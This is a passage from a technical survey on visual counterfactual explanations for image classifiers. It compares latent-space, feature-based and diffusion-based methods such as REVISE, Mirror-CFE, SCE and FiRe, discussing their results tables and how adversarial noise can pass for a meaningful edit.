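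To compare distances, they used each one to find a path between two photographs, with a generative model producing the pictures along the way. A straight line in the model's latent space gave warped, ambiguous pictures halfway. Pixel distance gave incoherent blends, and ordinary features gave better pictures that still faded or changed class abruptly. Robust features gave smooth transitions. These are visual judgements of chosen examples, but using the same generative model throughout isolates the effect of the distance.

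A robust distance can make the picture less faithful to the classifier, because it penalises changes to which ordinary networks are unusually sensitive, and the classifier being explained is an ordinary network. If the classifier relies on a fine texture that the robust network ignores, the search could use that texture without adding much to the distance. If the robust network reacts strongly to the texture, the search will probably avoid it and show something else.

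### Searching in a compressed code

A generative model's decoder, g, turns a code z into a picture. A latent search changes the numbers in the code, decodes it after each step, and gives the decoded picture x' = g(z) to the classifier. It needs the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the code, which the chain rule supplies:

∇_z L = Jᵀ · ∇_x' L

J is the decoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each pixel changes as each number in the code changes. For a digit image of 784 pixels and a code of 16 numbers, J has 784 rows and 16 columns. Each column is a pattern of pixel changes, and the chain rule multiplies each entry in that column by the matching pixel's slope and adds up the results.

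In the stroke example from the previous section, brightening thirty of the pixels that close the top of the 4 raises the score, and brightening the other twenty lowers it. Suppose one number in the code controls the brightness of the whole stroke. The search then can't brighten the thirty helpful pixels without the other twenty, so it can use only the stroke's total effect on the score. It also can't add static elsewhere, because no number in the code produces static.

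A small step of size α in the code changes the picture by about −α · J · Jᵀ · ∇_x' L. Multiplying by J · Jᵀ removes any part of the pixel gradient that the decoder's patterns can't produce. If the decoder leaves a corner pixel black for every code, that pixel's row in J is zero and the pixel never changes.

Dombrowski and colleagues extend this argument to invertible models, whose codes have as many numbers as the picture has pixels. Such a model can produce any picture, including static, so its filter doesn't remove any direction completely. But it learns to turn ordinary random codes into pictures near the data manifold, which requires changes to the code to move the picture a lot along the manifold and very little away from it. Suppose a small change to the code moves the picture at a rate of 1 along the manifold and 0.01 away from it. The filter applies each rate twice, so it multiplies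 the part of the gradient pointing away from the manifold by 0.0001. This explains why their latent searches stayed close to the helix. This explanation depends on the model having learned the manifold well, and on steps small enough for the rates to stay roughly constant.

REVISE, the method of Joshi and colleagues (2019), adds a distance penalty to a search in the code of a variational autoencoder. In the convention used here, it minimises

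L(z) = prediction loss(f(g(z)), p) + λ · d(x, g(z))

Latent-CF has no distance penalty. It starts from the original picture's code and changes that code until the classifier's output reaches the threshold. This method had the highest density scores in the comparison on 4s and 9s.

Both methods have to encode the picture first, and g usually doesn't reproduce x exactly. The difference between x and x' therefore includes reconstruction errors as well as the edit. A user can isolate the edit by comparing x' with the decoded picture from the start of the search. The user should also check that the classifier still gives the decoded picture the original class.

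### Latent search without a distance penalty

Goldwasser and Hooker deliberately keep their method, Counterfactual Attacks, simple. It encodes the image, follows the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the code, and stops when the output passes the target. They present it as the first counterfactual method to imitate an iterative adversarial attack in this way, though Latent-CF and Dombrowski and colleagues' search take nearly the same steps. They omit the distance penalty partly because λ is hard to choose and partly because a sparsity penalty would rule out changes to the whole picture, such as different lighting.

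The MNIST experiment used a variational autoencoder with a 64-number code. The classifier was trained for only one pass through the data, to an accuracy of 97%, so that it would make enough mistakes to study. It mistook one 6 for a 0, then classified it correctly as the stroke at the top left grew longer. A 4 became a 9 when its left prong curled over and extended. A person might make similar edits with a pencil.

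They also trained StyleGAN3, a generator of realistic photographs, on celebrity faces, which took three days on four graphics cards. Some faces decoded poorly, with a different profile, eyes or hair, before the search changed anything. For the others, they trained simple classifiers on the codes to recognise attributes such as lipstick and facial hair, then reported which attributes the edit changed. One edit shortened a person's hair, but the list of attributes didn't include hair length, so the scores didn't reflect that change.

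Goldwasser and Hooker didn't compare their method with a pixel search or measure plausibility. Their examples show that a simple latent search can work, but not how often.

Zaher and colleagues compared several latent searches on animal photographs, using StyleGAN2. Their own method starts with a path from the original picture x to a real picture of the target class, and shortens this path under the robust feature distance. It then lets the far end move and adds the classifier's loss. From time to time, it replaces the far end with the picture on the path closest to x that the classifier already assigns to the target class. The search therefore approaches x from the target class, whereas the other methods start at x and may stop at the first adversarial picture they reach.

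The next table gives their results. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the features a standard network extracts from a set of edited pictures with those it extracts from real ones. Lower values mean the two sets are more alike.

| Method | Pixel L2 distance | Robust feature distance | FID | Reached target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | 18.5 | 98% |
| Latent gradient descent, as in Dombrowski and colleagues | 1.49 | 2.90 | 23.5 | 92% |
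| Zaher and colleagues | 1.14 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 95% |

REVISE's results stayed closest to the original images in pixel distance, but Zaher and colleagues judged all the illustrated ones to be adversarial examples. Searching through a decoder therefore doesn't guarantee a meaningful edit, especially when a pixel penalty keeps the image close to x. StyleGAN2 can produce a wide variety of detail, which leaves more room for adversarial changes than a 16-number code for digits does.

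The robust feature distance favours their method, which minimises a distance of the same kind. They measured it with a different robust network, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it. The lower FID is more independent evidence. The comparison does not include a pixel search. Training each StyleGAN2 model took about 140 hours on a high-end graphics card.

### Starting from the classifier's own features

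Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object that most generative methods search a code that has nothing to do with the classifier. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier's last layer of features as the code. The classifier's final step is linear in these features, so the boundary between two classes is flat, and the closest point on it has an exact formula. If h is the feature vector of x, w is the difference between the two classes' weights, and s = w · h + b is the score, the method moves to

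h_k = h − 2k · (s/‖w‖²) · w

At k = 0.5, this is DeepFool's formula applied to features instead of pixels, and h_k lies on the boundary. At k = 1, h_k is the mirror image of h across the boundary. The published formula omits one division by the length of w, so it is correct only when that length is 1. A generator then turns h_k into a picture, and gradually raising k shows the transition from one class to the other.

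Chowdhury and colleagues first trained the generator with an ordinary penalty on the pixel distance from x. It learned to return the original picture, again with imperceptible noise that changed the classifier's output. They replaced the penalty with a rule that relative distances between pictures should roughly match those between their features. For example, if h_k is twice as far from h as from the features of a real target-class picture, the generated picture should be about twice as far from x as from that real picture.

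To detect adversarial noise, they blurred each counterfactual and ran the classifier on it again, because blurring weakens fine noise much more than it weakens pen strokes. The table below gives the MNIST results for three pairs of similar digits (3 and 8, 4 and 9, and 5 and 6). The pixel baseline is a standard adversarial attack that uses projected gradient descent.

| Method | L1 distance | FID | Target class | Target class after blurring |
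|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 0.42 | 15.62 | 100% | 74% |
| REVISE | 0.08 | 1.96 | 2% | 15% |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 0.16 | 3.25 | 100% | 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, mirror image | 0.26 | 3.20 | 100% | 99% |

The pixel search always reached the target class, but about a quarter of its images were no longer assigned to that class after blurring, and Chowdhury and colleagues describe the results as overlaid with noise. Its L1 distance is the largest in the table. A pixel search that stops at the decision boundary normally stays very close to x, so this one may have continued well past the boundary. The comparison therefore probably overstates how far a pixel search has to move from x to reach the target class.

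The blur test also misses some noise. On blood-cell images, 99% of the pixel search's results kept the target class after blurring.

In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, only 2% of REVISE's pictures reached the target class. Its good distance and FID probably come from the failed searches, because a picture that has barely changed is close to the original and looks real. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that these scores may instead come from adversarial examples. REVISE reached the target class 98% of the time in Zaher and colleagues' experiment, so the 2% figure probably reflects the settings Chowdhury and colleagues used.

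Mirror-CFE describes its images just past the decision boundary as adversarial for most of the clothing examples shown and for the blood-cell example. These images became convincing only as k approached 1, when the edit was larger.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Diffusion methods for counterfactuals, such as DiME and the method of Augustin and colleagues (2022), add enough noise to the original picture to hide some of its detail. They then remove the noise step by step while the classifier's gradient steers the picture towards the target class.

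The classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradients are unreliable on noisy ones. DiME therefore completes the denoising at every step to give the classifier a clean image, which is slow. A later version, FastDiME, estimates the clean image in one step, which is faster but less accurate.

Bender and colleagues' smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) passes the picture through a diffusion model and sends the gradient back through the same model, which filters out much of what doesn't fit real pictures. The gradient comes from the previous section's smoothed stand-in for the classifier. After each step, SCE also restores parts of the original picture.

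They tested what each part contributes on artificial pictures of a square on a plain background. The classifier should have used the brightness of the square, but in the training data this correlated with the brightness of the background, and the classifier had learned to use the background instead. The third column of the next table gives the share of successful counterfactuals that also changed the output of a second network trained to imitate the classifier. The last column gives the reduction in the classifier's errors after a simulated user with perfect knowledge used the counterfactuals to correct the training data.

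| Method | Output changed | Second network agreed | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| SCE without the diffusion filter | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| SCE without smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | −3.3% |

The method in the second row is the closest in the experiment to a pixel search, though it still uses a diffusion model to restore parts of the original. It did much worse than the full method but removed more errors than DiME or FastDiME, which both use a diffusion model to keep pictures realistic. In this dataset, smoothing the classifier mattered at least as much as filtering the gradient. But the pictures vary in only four ways, so the result may be different for photographs.

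On photographs of faces, with "blond" as the class to change, the second network agreed with 97.8% of SCE's counterfactuals, 64.1% of DiME's and 52.3% of FastDiME's. This test may favour SCE, which also searches on a network trained to imitate the classifier. SCE's counterfactuals were more reliable but harder to find. On microscope images of tissue, SCE changed the output in 53% of cases, compared with 93% for DiME.

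*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level throughout the search. It first mixes 60% of the original picture with 40% noise. A network predicts a clean picture from this mixture in one step, and the classifier evaluates the prediction. FiRe then uses the chain rule to compute the gradient with respect to the mixture and adjusts the mixture accordingly. It repeats this process up to 15 times, stopping when the target probability reaches 0.85.

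FiRe also restricts the edit to one region of the picture. It finds the pixels to which the classifier responds most strongly (5% of the picture when changing a smile) and keeps the largest connected group, with a small margin around it. Outside this region, the result is identical to the original.

For smiles on 256 by 256 pixel faces, FiRe had an FID of 1.98 and reached the target class in 99.9% of cases. MaskDiME, the strongest recent diffusion method in the comparison, had an FID of 2.51 and a success rate of 99.4%. FiRe changed an average of 1.22 facial attributes other than the smile, compared with 1.41 for MaskDiME. On a set of smaller faces, FiRe made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about a third of MaskDiME's time. This time excludes training the network that predicts clean pictures, which took 20.4 hours on four graphics cards.

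The low FID is largely due to FiRe's mask, which reduced the FID of the same fixed-noise search from 19.13 to 3.97. Copying most of the original photograph makes the result look real whatever the generator does, so FID is weak evidence about the edited area. Zeng and colleagues compared FiRe only with generative methods, so their results don't show how much it improves on a pixel search.

### Who draws the plausible detail

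A critic can object that these pictures look convincing because of the generator, with very little contribution from the classifier. In the stroke example, the generator determines the stroke's shape, including the twenty pixels that lower the score, while the classifier's slopes determine only how bright the stroke becomes.

Mirror-CFE was meant to avoid this problem by using only the classifier's features. It worked for small pictures, but larger ones came out blurry or artificial. Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that the classifier's final features don't contain the fine detail, so they added connections that carry detail from earlier layers to the generator. They also trained the generator to make its pictures look real. Much of what a viewer sees therefore still comes from something other than the features that decide the class.

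Altmeyer and colleagues' training experiments offer some indirect support for the objection. When they used REVISE to generate the training counterfactuals, the network's plausibility usually improved less than with the other searches, and it got worse more often. They had expected this, because REVISE's counterfactuals depend heavily on the autoencoder and so give the network less information about its own mistakes. Most of this evidence comes from small artificial datasets, not images.

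Generated pictures can still be informative despite this objection, because the classifier determines which of the generator's possible edits the search chooses. Bender and colleagues tested this by adding a small copyright tag to the corner of face photographs so that it correlated with smiling, and the classifier learned to use the tag. A method that drew convincing smiles regardless of the classifier would have missed this flaw. With SCE's counterfactuals, the simulated user removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors on photographs without this correlation, compared with 3.0% with DiME's and 8.3% with FastDiME's. All three methods use a diffusion model, so realistic pictures alone did not reveal the flaw.

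The generator's training images included the kind of mark the classifier relied on, or the generator could at least produce and remove it. If a classifier relies on a faint pattern from one brand of scanner and the decoder smooths that pattern away, a latent search can't show it, however well it follows the classifier's gradient. A pixel search could still find the pattern, though it might be hard to recognise among the other changes.
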